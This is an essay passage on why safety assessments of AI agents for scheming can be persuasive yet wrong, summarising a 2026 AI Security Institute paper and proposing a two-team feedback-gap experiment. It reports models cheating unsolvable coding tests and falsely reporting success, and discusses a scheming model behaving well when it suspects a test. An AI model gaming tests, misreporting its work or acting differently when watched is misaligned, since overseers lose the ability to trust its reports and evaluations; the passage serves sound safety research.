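An overseer rarely relies on a single warning. Developers combine many kinds of evidence into an overall judgment, and they increasingly use AI systems to help produce it. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute consider judgments about the probability that a new AI agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that such judgments could be persuasive and catastrophically wrong even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

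Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can safely give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers therefore measure substitutes, such as answers on honesty tests, and must judge how much these reveal about the behavior they care about. People make systematic mistakes in such judgments, and there are no known correct answers to check them against. If developers use human approval to train AI systems that do research, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones people overlook, much as a search for high rewards finds the failures that trigger no warning.

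Combining the results of several tests can add another error if the tests are wrongly treated as independent. Suppose ten independent tests would each miss half of all scheming models. All ten would miss only about one in a thousand. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and none works without it, the chance that they all miss a scheming model is at least 10%. Each study might be sound, and the overall assessment would still be far too confident. In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes, but here the first clear evidence might come from a misaligned model that people are already using.

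Bowkis and colleagues also point to errors in current models' work, which seem to get worse on harder tasks. On coding tasks that have no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The researchers acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They show how safety assessments could fail but don't estimate how likely this is.

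Developers can test their assessment methods on questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that an expert can check but a non-expert can't, which would show whether a method helps non-experts reach the right answer. They also suggest using finished research whose results are too recent for the AI agents to have learned. OpenAI's forecasts show that developers can also test their methods against real behavior. The 21-fold error was found only when somebody compared a specific prediction with the outcome, and the researchers could then look for its cause.

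This reply is convincing for failures that are common and mild enough to be counted, but weaker for rare ones. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations. If a behavior never appeared in that sample, its true rate could still be as high as 2.3 per million (at 95% confidence), or 2,300 cases in a billion conversations. A scheming model might also behave well whenever it suspected a test. Simulated conversations reduce this problem, since models identified them as tests about as rarely as they did real conversations. But a good record with models that don't scheme can't show that the method would work on one that does.

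### An experiment that could settle the matter

None of these studies tests whether an overseer can find an unknown gap in feedback before training. Two teams could test this. The first would prepare a few hundred sets of feedback, some with a gap and others with the extra examples needed to close it. Some sets would also contain consistent labeling mistakes. For each set, the team would keep a secret list of situations that distinguish the intended behavior from unintended ones.

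The second team would get the feedback and the untrained models, and could use any method, including Bayesian calculations, ensembles, audits of written rules and forecasts from the data. It would first submit a list of situations where it expected misbehavior, to show whether it could find gaps in the feedback unaided. The first team would then reveal its situations, mixed with many harmless ones, and the second team would state a probability of misbehavior for each. After that, nobody could change a prediction or a threshold.

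The teams would then train several models on each set of feedback, with different random seeds and starting models, and save copies after light, moderate and heavy optimization. People who had no part in the original labeling would judge the behavior, using exact checkers where possible. The forecasts would have to be more accurate than predictions based on the average rate of misbehavior, predictions based on the rate in earlier models, and the guesses of a strong language model that had only read the data. The teams would score label errors, loss of quality, breaches of the rules and harmful actions separately.

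The most important result would be how often models misbehaved where there had been no warning, and whether that rate rose with optimization. Half of the training runs should penalize outputs that trigger warnings, since developers will be tempted to do this. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.2%, the teams would need to see no failures in about 1,500 independent situations without a warning, at each level of optimization. Situations from the same set of feedback tend to go wrong together, so they aren't fully independent, and the experiment therefore needs many sets.

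A model might learn the intended goal by luck, even though its feedback allowed another. A warning about that feedback would be correct, but the teams would count it as a false alarm if they scored only behavior. The first team could check for this by training two more models on different background documents and then giving both the same feedback, as Li and colleagues did in their cheese experiment. If both models fitted the feedback equally well but then acted differently, the feedback was insufficient to specify the intended behavior, regardless of how the other models had acted.
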